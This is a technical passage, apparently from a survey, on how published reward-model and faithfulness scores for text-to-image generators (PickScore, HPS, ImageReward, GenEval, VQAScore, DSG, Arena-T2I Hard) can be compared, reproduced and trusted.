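| HPSv3 | Centre of a bell curve of possible scores, with no fixed limits | 2.7 (one generator) | 7.5 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Predicted rating, nominally from 1 to 10 | 5.4 (one generator) | 6.2 |

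The ranges come from the papers in this section and cover several prompt sets, so they show typical scores rather than limits. For example, images that Ma and colleagues obtained by repeated selection averaged more than 11 on HPSv3, far above the HPSv3 values in the table.

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but averages for real generators occupy only a small part of that range. The 20 generators in Wu and colleagues' benchmark range from GLIDE, an early diffusion model, to Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, and within any one style their scores all fall within five points on the 0–100 scale. Differences in the first decimal place therefore matter, which corresponds to the third decimal place on the raw cosine scale. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting four decimal places and a standard deviation.

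ImageReward averages can be positive or negative, but the sign has no meaning by itself. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.13 on real users' prompts and −0.09 on captions of photographs.

The LAION aesthetic predictor was trained on ratings of individual images rather than choices between images, so the difference between two of its scores doesn't convert into a probability that people prefer one image to the other.

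Some training programs also rescale a score before using it. Saini and colleagues divide PickScore by 26 when they add it to other rewards, which turns 22.35 into 0.86. A reported PickScore below 1 may have been rescaled in a similar way.

### Scores before and after reward training

Most recent papers report scores on DrawBench, a list of 200 prompts in 11 categories introduced with Google's Imagen generator. All scores in the next two tables are for DrawBench prompts in their original wording. They come from *Flow-GRPO* (2025), *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and the two papers already named. Flow-GRPO, MEND, DiffusionNFT, AC-Flow and PromptRL are methods for training a generator on a reward.

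| Generator | Source | Pixels, steps, guidance scale | Method and reward | PickScore | HPSv2 or v2.1, × 100 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | *Flow-GRPO* | Steps 40, others not given with the scores | Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 22.34 → 23.53 | – | 0.87 → 1.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Saini and colleagues | 512, 40, 4.5 | Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 22.35 → 23.52 | 28.0 → 31.6 | 0.83 → 1.27 |
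| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Saini and colleagues | 512, 40, 4.5 | MEND, PickScore | 22.35 → 23.70 | 28.0 → 31.9 | 0.83 → 1.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Saini and colleagues | 512, 40, 4.5 before and 1 after | DiffusionNFT, five rewards | 22.35 → 23.82 | 28.0 → 33.1 | 0.83 → 1.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Saini and colleagues | 512, 40, 1 | MEND, PickScore | 20.58 → 24.03 | 20.7 → 30.1 | −0.52 → 1.13 |
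| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Saini and colleagues | 512, 40, 1 | MEND, PickScore | 20.36 → 23.70 | 21.5 → 29.8 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Fan and colleagues | Not given with the scores | AC-Flow, CLIP similarity | – | 27.67 → 30.59 | 0.13 → 1.20 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Saini and colleagues | 1024, 9, 1 | MEND, PickScore | 22.86 → 24.10 | 29.5 → 31.5 | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | Wang and colleagues | 1024, 20, not given | PromptRL, PickScore | ? → 24.01 | ? → 31.79 | – |

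The FLUX.1-dev row lacks a baseline, which is a common problem. Wang and colleagues report the generator's score after training it further, but their comparison has no PickScore or HPS for the unmodified version, so readers can't tell how much the training added. The comparison does include FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative, but that is a different model and can't serve as the baseline.

Wang and colleagues do give scores for eight other unmodified generators:

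| Generator | PickScore | HPS × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.92 | 23.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 22.14 | 26.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 22.38 | 28.56 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 22.64 | 29.39 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 22.79 | 29.03 |
| Z-Image | 20.14 | 28.22 |
| Qwen-Image | 23.05 | 30.40 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 23.16 | 30.79 |

Newer generators mostly score higher, but Z-Image has the lowest PickScore in the table, 20.14, below even Stable Diffusion 1.5. On UnifiedReward, another trained reward model, only Qwen-Image beats it, and Saini and colleagues measured a PickScore of 22.86 for its distilled version, Z-Image-Turbo. The 20.14 seems more likely to be a misprint or the result of an unsuitable setting than a real score, so it isn't a reliable reference unless a rerun confirms it.

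Reward training can put an older generator ahead of a newer one on the score used for training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a PickScore of 23.33, higher than the unmodified Qwen-Image-2512. On HPS, which was not used in that training, it scored 29.80, a point below Qwen-Image-2512.

### Why one generator has several published scores

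Saini and colleagues report PickScores of 20.58 and 22.35 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used the same prompts, resolution and number of steps for both, and changed only the guidance scale. The difference of 1.77 is larger than the gain from Flow-GRPO training.

How large a training gain looks also depends on the guidance scale used for the reference value. MEND raised the PickScore from 20.58 to 24.03 with both versions at a scale of 1, a gain of 3.45. People would normally run the unmodified generator at a higher scale, and the gain over its score at 4.5 is 1.68. About half of the 3.45 was therefore available without any training, just by raising the guidance scale. The comparison at 1 is still useful for judging training methods, and a generator that works well at that scale needs less compute because it can skip the unprompted estimate at every step.

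When settings match, different teams get nearly identical PickScores. Saini and colleagues compared their pipeline's scores with those in earlier papers and got 22.35 versus 22.34 for the unmodified generator at a guidance scale of 4.5, 20.58 versus 20.51 at a scale of 1, and 23.52 versus 23.53 for the Flow-GRPO version. If two papers' PickScores differ by much more than 0.1 for the same generator and prompts, the cause is probably different settings, not chance.

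Differences in resolution and number of steps probably explain a smaller discrepancy. Wang and colleagues got 23.33 for Flow-GRPO and 23.63 for DiffusionNFT, each exactly 0.19 lower than the 23.52 and 23.82 that Saini and colleagues got. Wang and colleagues state 1024 pixels and 20 steps, while Saini and colleagues state 512 pixels and 40 steps. The same shift in two separately trained models is consistent with a shared cause like this, although the guidance scale may also have differed.

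Older generators' scores can drop much more when the resolution changes. Wu and colleagues generated 512-pixel images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and reported an HPSv2 of 27.23 on DrawBench. Wang and colleagues report 23.71 for the closely related version 1.5. That 3.5-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 20 generators Wu and colleagues tested on DrawBench. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was built for 512-pixel images, so generating at 1024 would make its images much worse. A different version of the scorer may also explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues write only "HPS".

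Their two tables also give different HPS values for Stable Diffusion 3, 26.95 in one and 28.56 in the other. The DiffusionNFT scores match to within 0.01, so whatever changed affected only the unmodified generator. A different guidance scale for Stable Diffusion 3 could explain the gap, because DiffusionNFT is meant to run at a scale of 1 and Stable Diffusion 3 is not, but neither table gives the scale used.

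Fan and colleagues report an ImageReward of 0.13 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 3, which is hard to trust for a similar reason. Every trained version in their comparison scores at least 0.79, including one trained with the RAFT method whose HPSv2 is lower than the unmodified generator's. If training had improved the images that much, HPSv2 should have risen too. The unmodified generator may have run at an unfavourable setting, in which case the published jump to 1.20 overstates the effect of training.

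Prompt rewriting is the last major setting. Many services have a language model expand the user's prompt before the generator receives it. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL:

| Generator | PickScore, original → rewritten | HPS × 100, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 22.30 → 22.34 | 26.95 → 27.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | 23.63 → 23.21 | 31.78 → 30.66 |
| Flow-GRPO | 23.33 → 23.13 | – |

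Rewriting the prompts helped the unmodified generator slightly and hurt the trained ones, so DiffusionNFT's PickScore lead over Stable Diffusion 3 shrank from 1.33 to 0.87. A paper that uses rewritten prompts should also state which wording the reward model received, because an image can match the rewritten prompt closely while adding things the original doesn't mention.

### Prompt sets and random seeds

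A generator's score also depends on the prompts. *Flow-GRPO* reports PickScores for unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium of 22.34 on DrawBench and 21.72 on the test prompts of its preference-training task. This 0.62 difference is about half of what training added on DrawBench.

No fixed correction can convert scores from one prompt set to another, because a change of prompts affects each generator differently. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Openjourney, a community version of Stable Diffusion, had the highest ImageReward on real users' prompts (0.26), and DALL-E 2 came third (0.21). On captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, DALL-E 2 came first with 0.54 and Openjourney third with −0.05. Different settings may explain part of the change, since the caption test used 256-pixel images and a separately tuned guidance scale.

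Human rankings suggest that users' prompts are better than captions for comparing generators. On users' prompts, ImageReward put six generators in the same order as the human evaluators, while its order on captions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with that human ranking. Six generators is a small test, and ImageReward agreed less well with people when Kirstain and colleagues compared 45 combinations of model and guidance scale. They computed one set of ratings from about 14,000 choices by real users and another from each reward model's predictions. The correlation between the two sets was 0.79 for PickScore, 0.67 for the original HPS and 0.49 for ImageReward.

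The choice of prompts also affects how far apart generators score. The 20 generators span 4.5 HPSv2 points on Wu and colleagues' concept-art prompts but only 2.8 on DrawBench, so a half-point gap means more on DrawBench.

Comparing scores for single images across prompts is risky because Bradley–Terry training only compares images made from the same prompt, so it sets no common baseline. A developer who keeps only images with a PickScore above 22 may be selecting prompts that tend to score high, as well as better images. Subtracting two generators' scores on each prompt and then averaging the differences is safer.

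Xu and colleagues' best-of-64 test provides a rough estimate of how much scores vary between random seeds, which set the starting noise. Choosing the best of 64 images by ImageReward raised the average score by 1.23. If scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 64 should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.5. For a single image, this variation is larger than the whole gain from Flow-GRPO training.

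Averaging removes most of this noise. If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 200 prompts with one image each has an uncertainty of about 0.04. With five images per prompt, the number Saini and colleagues generated, the uncertainty falls below 0.02. They also gave every model the same starting noise, which removes some of the remaining chance differences.

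The prompts are a larger source of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues split the 800 prompts of each style into ten groups of 80 and reported the standard deviation of the group averages. It was 0.16 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on animation prompts, which gives the average over all 800 a standard error of about 0.05. They report a standard deviation of 0.57 on DrawBench and consider that prompt list too small for a stable evaluation. Two generators tested on the same prompts share much of this variation, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score.

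A published "±" value can measure any of these things. Fan and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 3 an HPSv2 of 27.67 ± 0.88 and describe the 0.88 as a standard error over three seeds. That is far too large to come from seeds when the score is averaged over 200 prompts, and their ImageReward for the same generator varies by only 0.01. The 0.88 is close to the spread Wu and colleagues found between groups of prompts, so it may be that kind of spread.

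### Real photographs as a reference point

Researchers can score real photographs and generated images against the same captions and use the photographs' scores as a reference. This seems appealing because a photograph has no seed, guidance scale or number of steps, but it works only for scenes that someone has photographed. Kirstain and colleagues point out that people mostly want generators for fiction, which no camera can capture.

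A generator can also beat a photograph on a preference score without being more realistic, so a photograph's score is not an upper limit. When Kirstain and colleagues had people rank images from nine combinations of model and guidance scale on MS-COCO captions, their ranking correlated at −0.90 with the ranking by Fréchet Inception Distance, which is based on similarity to photographs. People tended to prefer the more vivid images that stronger guidance produces, which look less like the photographs in MS-COCO.

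The reward model's training data also affects how well it scores photographs. PickScore and ImageReward were trained only on generated images. HPSv2's training data includes about 28,000 MS-COCO photographs, and HPSv3's includes high-quality photographs, which Ma and colleagues credit for its sensible ranking of generators. Even HPSv2 was less reliable in close cases. It agreed with people on 96% of comparisons between a photograph and a GLIDE image, but on only 74% of those between a photograph and a DALL-E 2 image. A row of scores for photographs is a useful addition to a table if the paper says which photographs it used.

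### What a reference value must record

A published score is usable as a reference value if another team could reproduce it. That requires:

- the reward model, its version and the scale of the printed score
- the exact generator and, if it has been trained, the reward and the number of updates
- the prompt set, the number of prompts, any rewriting, and the wording that the reward model received
- the resolution, the sampler, the number of steps and the guidance scale
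- the number of images per prompt and whether anyone selected among them
- what the stated uncertainty measures.

Saini and colleagues' scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium come closest to meeting this standard. A team with a new result can run the unmodified generator through its own pipeline at 512 pixels, 40 steps and a guidance scale of 4.5. If the average PickScore on DrawBench is close to 22.35, the pipeline probably works. The team should then compare its new generator's score with the one it measured for the unmodified generator, and use the published score only to check the pipeline.

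### From a score gap to a predicted win rate

The difference between two printed PickScores can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. Kirstain and colleagues define the score as the product of the prompt and image vectors, multiplied by a learned factor, and their training loss applies that formula to the difference between two scores. The code published with the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes the factor in the scores it prints, so they need no rescaling.

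*Flow-GRPO* reports that training raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DrawBench from 22.34 to 23.53, a gap of 1.19:

P(trained image preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.19) ≈ 77%

The paper also reports that the trained generator scored 23.31 on the other prompt set, where the unmodified generator scored 21.72. The gap of 1.59 predicts an 83% win rate for the trained generator. This score is easy to mistake for a DrawBench result, but subtracting the DrawBench score of 22.34 from it would give a prediction of 73% that is not valid, because the two scores come from different prompt sets.

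Even 77% is approximate, because it assumes every pair of images has the average gap. Some pairs differ by much more, and some favour the unmodified generator. This variation lowers the predicted win rate, because a probability can't exceed 100%, so very large gaps add little. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 2, the predicted win rate would be about 68%.

More importantly, the 77% is PickScore's own prediction about a generator trained to raise PickScore. If the training exploited errors in the score, the prediction contains the same errors. Other reward models give very different answers for the same generators. From Saini and colleagues' scores before and after Flow-GRPO training, the formula gives:

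| Reward model | Gap | Predicted win rate of the trained version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.44 | 61% |
| PickScore | 1.17 | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 3.6 | 97% |

The ImageReward figure assumes that the printed score is the trained output without rescaling, and the HPSv2.1 figure assumes a learned factor of 100. At most one of the three figures can match people's actual preference.

Win rates predicted from score gaps have been both too high and too low when compared with human votes. In the best-of-64 test, the win rate predicted from ImageReward gaps was 77% for ImageReward's picks, 4 points too high, and 64% for PickScore's picks, 8 points too low.

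A small human comparison would be enough to choose between 61%, 76% and 97%. If 200 people each judged a different pair of images, one pair per DrawBench prompt, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 or 7 percentage points.

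## Detectors and question checklists as measures of faithfulness

A reward score can rise because images look better or because they follow their prompts more closely, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Detectors and question checklists measure only how closely an image follows its prompt.

Reward models can be very bad at judging whether an image matches its caption. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, tested several on Winoground, a set of puzzles that each have two images and two captions. HPSv2 scored the right image higher for both captions in only 7.8% of the puzzles, and PickScore in 12.5%. Random scoring would achieve this in 25%. A model that always prefers the same image regardless of the caption would get zero, so results this far below chance suggest that both reward models often preferred the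 same image for both captions.

### GenEval's object detector

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, built a faithfulness test from 553 short prompts with fixed templates:

| Task | Prompts | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | The object is there |
| Two objects | 99 | Both objects are there |
| Counting | 80 | There are exactly two, three or four of the object |
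| Colour | 94 | The object has the right colour |
| Position | 100 | One object is left of, right of, above or below the other |
| Two colours | 100 | Each of two objects has its own colour |

The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on MS-COCO photographs to find 80 kinds of everyday object. It returns an outline, a bounding box and a confidence value for each object. The program ignores detections with a confidence below 0.3, or below 0.9 in the counting task, where the detector otherwise finds too many objects. To check position, it compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. To check colour, it crops the image to the object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to pick the closest match from a list of colours. An image passes only if every element is right, and the final score is the average pass rate over the six tasks.

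Ghosh and colleagues validated GenEval against five people's judgements on each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIP similarity, with the best pass mark chosen for each task, reached 80% on all images and 87% on the unanimous ones. It trailed GenEval most in counting, by 22 points. GenEval's detector had trouble with clip art and with overlapping objects of the same kind, and holes in an object could cause errors in the colour check.

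### VQAScore's single question

Most real prompts don't fit a template. VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, works with any prompt. It puts the whole prompt into one question for a model that answers questions about images, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes":

VQAScore = P("yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

VQAScore can therefore give a doubtful match a score such as 0.6 instead of a pass or fail. Lin and colleagues compared several metrics with human labels using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. Guessing gives 50%. On DrawBench prompts, VQAScore reached 85.3%, PickScore 72.3%, HPSv2 63.1% and plain CLIP 49.1%. VQAScore also chose the right image for both captions in 57.5% of the Winoground puzzles. Both VQAScore results used a question-answering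 model that the team trained itself. With public models, its DrawBench figure was about 82%.

A low VQAScore doesn't reveal which part of the prompt went wrong. Lists of questions do.

### TIFA, DSG and DPG-Bench

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to list the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. For "A photo of three dogs", the element "three" produces "are there three dogs?" and the multiple-choice question "how many dogs are there?" Another language model answers the questions from the prompt text alone, and TIFA drops any question where that answer differs from GPT-3's. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the generated image, and the TIFA score is the share it gets right.

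The TIFA benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. When people checked 1,000 questions that had passed the filter, they found seven unreasonable. TIFA scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgements, compared with 0.33 for CLIP similarity.

Later checklists mostly use yes/no questions. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) records which questions depend on others, and DPG-Bench applies this method to longer prompts that a language model has expanded. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie et al., 2026) puts the average DPG-Bench prompt at about 70 words. Some recent checklists still count every question separately. T2I-CoReBench, from *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang et al., 2025), has about 13,500 independent questions for 1,080 prompts.

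The difference matters when an object is missing. Suppose the prompt is "two red cups left of a blue plate" and the image shows two red cups to the left of a blue bowl:

| Question | Depends on | Judge's answer | Flat score | Score with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cup? | – | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Are there exactly two cups? | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Are the cups red? | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
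| 4. Is there a plate? | – | No | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Is the plate blue? | 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Are the cups left of the plate? | 1 and 4 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Checklist score | | | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Questions 5 and 6 only make sense if there is a plate, but a judge model can easily answer "yes" to them because something blue is in the right place. The image then gets credit on the flat checklist for the colour and position of a plate that isn't there. With dependencies, a "no" to question 4 changes the answers to 5 and 6 to "no". Under an all-or-nothing rule like GenEval's, the image would score zero.

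Dependencies also mean that one wrong "no" can lose an image several points. In an example from Ban and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash detected a peepal tree in an image when it answered the questions one at a time, but not when it answered them all together. In the second case, the image lost the point for the tree as well as those for its green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it.

A checklist's accuracy depends on its questions and the model that answers them. Lin and colleagues gave VQAScore, TIFA and DSG the same answering model and counted the Winoground puzzles in which each method matched both captions and both images correctly. VQAScore scored 46.0%, TIFA 16.0% and DSG 9.8%, where chance is 16.7%. For a prompt about someone talking angrily on the phone while another person sits happily, DSG generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which doesn't identify either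 person. The answering model, LLaVA-1.5, added to the errors by answering "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was "no". DSG did much better on DrawBench, with an AUROC of 78.8%, so its failures on Winoground reflect unusually convoluted sentences.

### Which measures follow human ratings

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve measures on 2,400 images that already had human ratings. The prompts tested composition, meaning which objects appear, what properties they have and how they relate to each other. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings for eight of the measures. DA Score, the only one of these not yet described, measures whether each object has the attributes the prompt gives it.

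| Prompt type | CLIP | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | DA Score | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Position, 2D | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
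| Position, 3D | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Other relations | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Counting | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Complex prompts | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

VQAScore has the highest mean correlation but leads on only two prompt types, 2D position and complex prompts. ImageReward leads on shape and texture, and the original HPS leads on relations such as a man holding a guitar. Several of these leads are too small to matter, since chance could move a correlation by roughly 0.1 in either direction if each prompt type had 300 images.

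ImageReward's mean is close to VQAScore's, so a reward model's scores can be quite informative about faithfulness. PickScore is less informative than plain CLIP, even though it is a fine-tuned CLIP model. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, averages 0.09.

Kasaei and colleagues also found that the question-based scores cluster near 1.0, which makes good images hard to tell apart. The images came from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. Neither this comparison nor Lin and colleagues' includes DPG-Bench, so neither shows how well DPG-Bench scores agree with human judgments.

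### GenEval's drift from human judgement

An automatic judge that agreed with people on old images may not agree with them on images from newer generators. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark drift, since the generators change while the program that judges them stays the same. They reran GenEval on eight generators and had three people label every image, collecting 23,226 annotations. The annotators answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether it was well made, and only the first answer counted. The table shows the percentage of images that passed, with the original prompts and with longer versions of them.

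| Generator | GenEval, original | People, original | GenEval, rewritten | People, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
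| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores are within about three points of the scores from human judgments for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This error changes the ranking. GenEval scores Bagel above Gemini on the original prompts, while people score Gemini more than five points above Bagel.

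Kamath and colleagues trace the problem to the detector's training photographs, which come from MS-COCO. These usually show dining tables from above or with people and chairs around them, and the detector missed the dining table in an image generated by Bagel. The position rule also causes errors. A suitcase correctly placed under a table overlaps the table's bounding box, so the image is likely to fail.

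GenEval is also saturated when humans judge the images, so the best generators have almost no room left to improve on it. FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image each pass on at least 94.8% of rewritten prompts.

Generators trained on a reward now reach high scores on GenEval. Wang and colleagues report 0.97 for PromptRL, which trains FLUX.1-dev together with a prompt rewriter and uses GenEval's result as a reward. Without the rewriter, it scores 0.94. These scores don't show that PromptRL is more faithful than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which scores 82.1% with GenEval's detector and 96.7% with human raters.

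It is also unclear how much of PromptRL's 17-point gain reflects better faithfulness. People already accepted 95.3% of the images unmodified FLUX.1-dev made from rewritten prompts, although GenEval passed only 79.6%. If the same held for PromptRL's starting point, fewer than 5 of the 17 points could be improvements in faithfulness, and the rest would come from making objects easier for the detector to recognize. This is a rough estimate because the rewriters differ. People accepted only 73.1% of the images for the original prompts, which left much more room for real improvement.

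Some trained generators also depend on GenEval's wording. When Wang and colleagues tested rewritten prompts, Flow-GRPO's GenEval score fell from 0.92 to 0.81, while unmodified Stable Diffusion 3's rose from 0.58 to 0.63.

### The remedy in GenEval 2

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts built from 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and the numbers from two to seven. Kamath and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by counting its atoms (objects, attributes, numbers and relations). For example, "Two red cups left of a blue plate" has six atoms. The benchmark has 100 prompts for each atom count from three to ten.

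People judged 85.3% of atoms correct in Qwen-Image's pictures for rewritten prompts, but only 35.8% of pictures correct in every atom. Most of this gap arises because a fully correct picture must get every atom right. If each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being correct, about 38% of pictures would be fully correct.

The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses one question per atom and records the probability that the judge model assigns to the right answer. The questions come from templates, so every atom is checked. The ordinary average of the probabilities estimates how many atoms are right. The geometric mean estimates whether the whole image is right, because one low value reduces it more than it reduces the ordinary average. In the example of the cups and the bowl, if the judge gives 0.05 for the plate and 0.95 for everything else, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the geometric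 mean is 0.58.

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge for all three, the geometric mean had an AUROC of 94.5% against human labels, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' finding that a single question works better, but the methods they compared it with used questions written by language models. Templates remove that source of error, although they only work for prompts that also came from templates.

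VQAScore also drifts. When Kamath and colleagues ran it with three successive Qwen vision-language models, the score agreed well with people on generators older than the Qwen model used and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, but Kamath and colleagues expect it could drift over a longer period.

Soft-TIFA's percentages can be inaccurate despite its high AUROC. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with the original prompts, the geometric mean averages 44.6%, but people judged only 31.0% of the images fully correct. The score is better for comparing generators than for estimating how often a generator succeeds.

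GenEval 2 also leaves more room for scores to rise. In *Read It Back*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-Image with a reward that measures how easily a vision-language model can recover the prompt from the image. The GenEval score rose from 87.9 to 90.5, and the GenEval 2 score from 32.4 to 60.1. Human labels would be a useful check on the GenEval 2 gain, because the default reward and GenEval 2's standard judge both use Qwen3-VL models. Training may have taught the generator to produce images that both models misjudge in the same way.

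### Arena-T2I Hard

GenEval 2 is difficult, but its prompts, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", are not the kind people write for work. Arena-T2I Hard, released in June 2026, uses 310 prompts that people submitted to a public voting site between January and March 2026. Ban and colleagues picked the longest prompts that also broke down into the most questions. The prompts average about 430 words and 31 questions. One asks for a portrait of a woman with two pupils in each eye, a particular tattoo on her right collarbone and a silver cross in her left ear.

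Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions and their dependencies, and Gemini 3 Flash answers them. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for eleven commercial systems, followed by two unmodified public generators. The same judge scored all three benchmarks.

| Generator | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.970 | 0.946 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 0.934 |
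| GPT-image-1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 0.914 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 0.954 | 0.917 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 0.954 | 0.921 |
| GPT-image-1 | 0.722 | 0.959 | 0.938 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.961 | 0.928 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 0.837 |
| Ideogram v3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 0.855 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.446 | 0.902 | – |
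| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.328 | 0.894 | – |

DPG-Bench and DSG barely separate the leading systems. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is within eight points of Gemini 3 Pro Image on DPG-Bench but 53 points behind on Arena-T2I Hard. DPG-Bench scores for the same model also vary between papers. Huang and colleagues list FLUX.1-dev at 83.8, while Ban and colleagues measured 90.2, possibly because they used a different judge or different settings.

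To choose a judge, Ban and colleagues generated one image with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for each of 100 ordinary user prompts, and a person answered 1,810 questions about the images. Gemini 3 Flash matched the person's answers 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. The person answered "yes" to 1,268 of the questions, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored about 70%.

The share of failures a judge catches is therefore more informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B caught between 81% and 85% of failures, meaning questions whose correct answer was "no". Qwen3-VL-32B caught only 49%, although its overall accuracy was just five points lower.

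These figures imply that Gemini 3 Flash also rejected about 2 to 4% of the correct details. If it does the same on DPG-Bench, a perfect generator would score about 0.96 to 0.98, the range the leading systems have already reached.

The accuracy test used an older generator and shorter prompts than Arena-T2I Hard, and one person provided all the labels. GenEval's history is a reason to repeat the test on images from the systems in the table.

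Ban and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depends on who writes the questions by having GPT-5.4 write a second set. Both sets produced usable scores for 243 of the 310 prompts. Every system scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower with the new questions, but none moved more than one place in the ranking, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.991. For individual prompts, the average correlation was 0.67, so the benchmark is much more reliable for ranking systems than for judging a single image.

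GPT-5.4 wrote about 43 questions per prompt. The paper gives two figures for Gemini 3 Pro, about 31 in its description of the benchmark and about 10 in this comparison, so it is unclear how much more detailed GPT-5.4's set was. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge for both sets, so any leniency towards Google's own image models would appear in both rankings.

### What these measures miss

Detectors and question checklists usually don't penalize unrequested additions. Ban and colleagues instruct the question writer to ask only about things the prompt mentions or implies, and GenEval's two-object task passes any image that contains both objects. The generator described earlier, which added a person to a picture of a chef hat behind a snowball, could still get full marks if the hat and the snowball were right.

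Detectors and checklists also give little weight to realism and workmanship. An image can pass the question "is the woman holding a cup?" even if her hand has six fingers. Checklists can ask about style if the prompt names one, but a "yes" to "is this a watercolour?" doesn't show whether the watercolour is good. Lin and colleagues list aesthetics among the things VQAScore doesn't evaluate.

If the question writer misreads the prompt or leaves out a requirement, even a perfect judge can't correct the score. The judge can also make errors. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tests for these by checking whether vision-language models can spot 27 specific kinds of failure in generated images.

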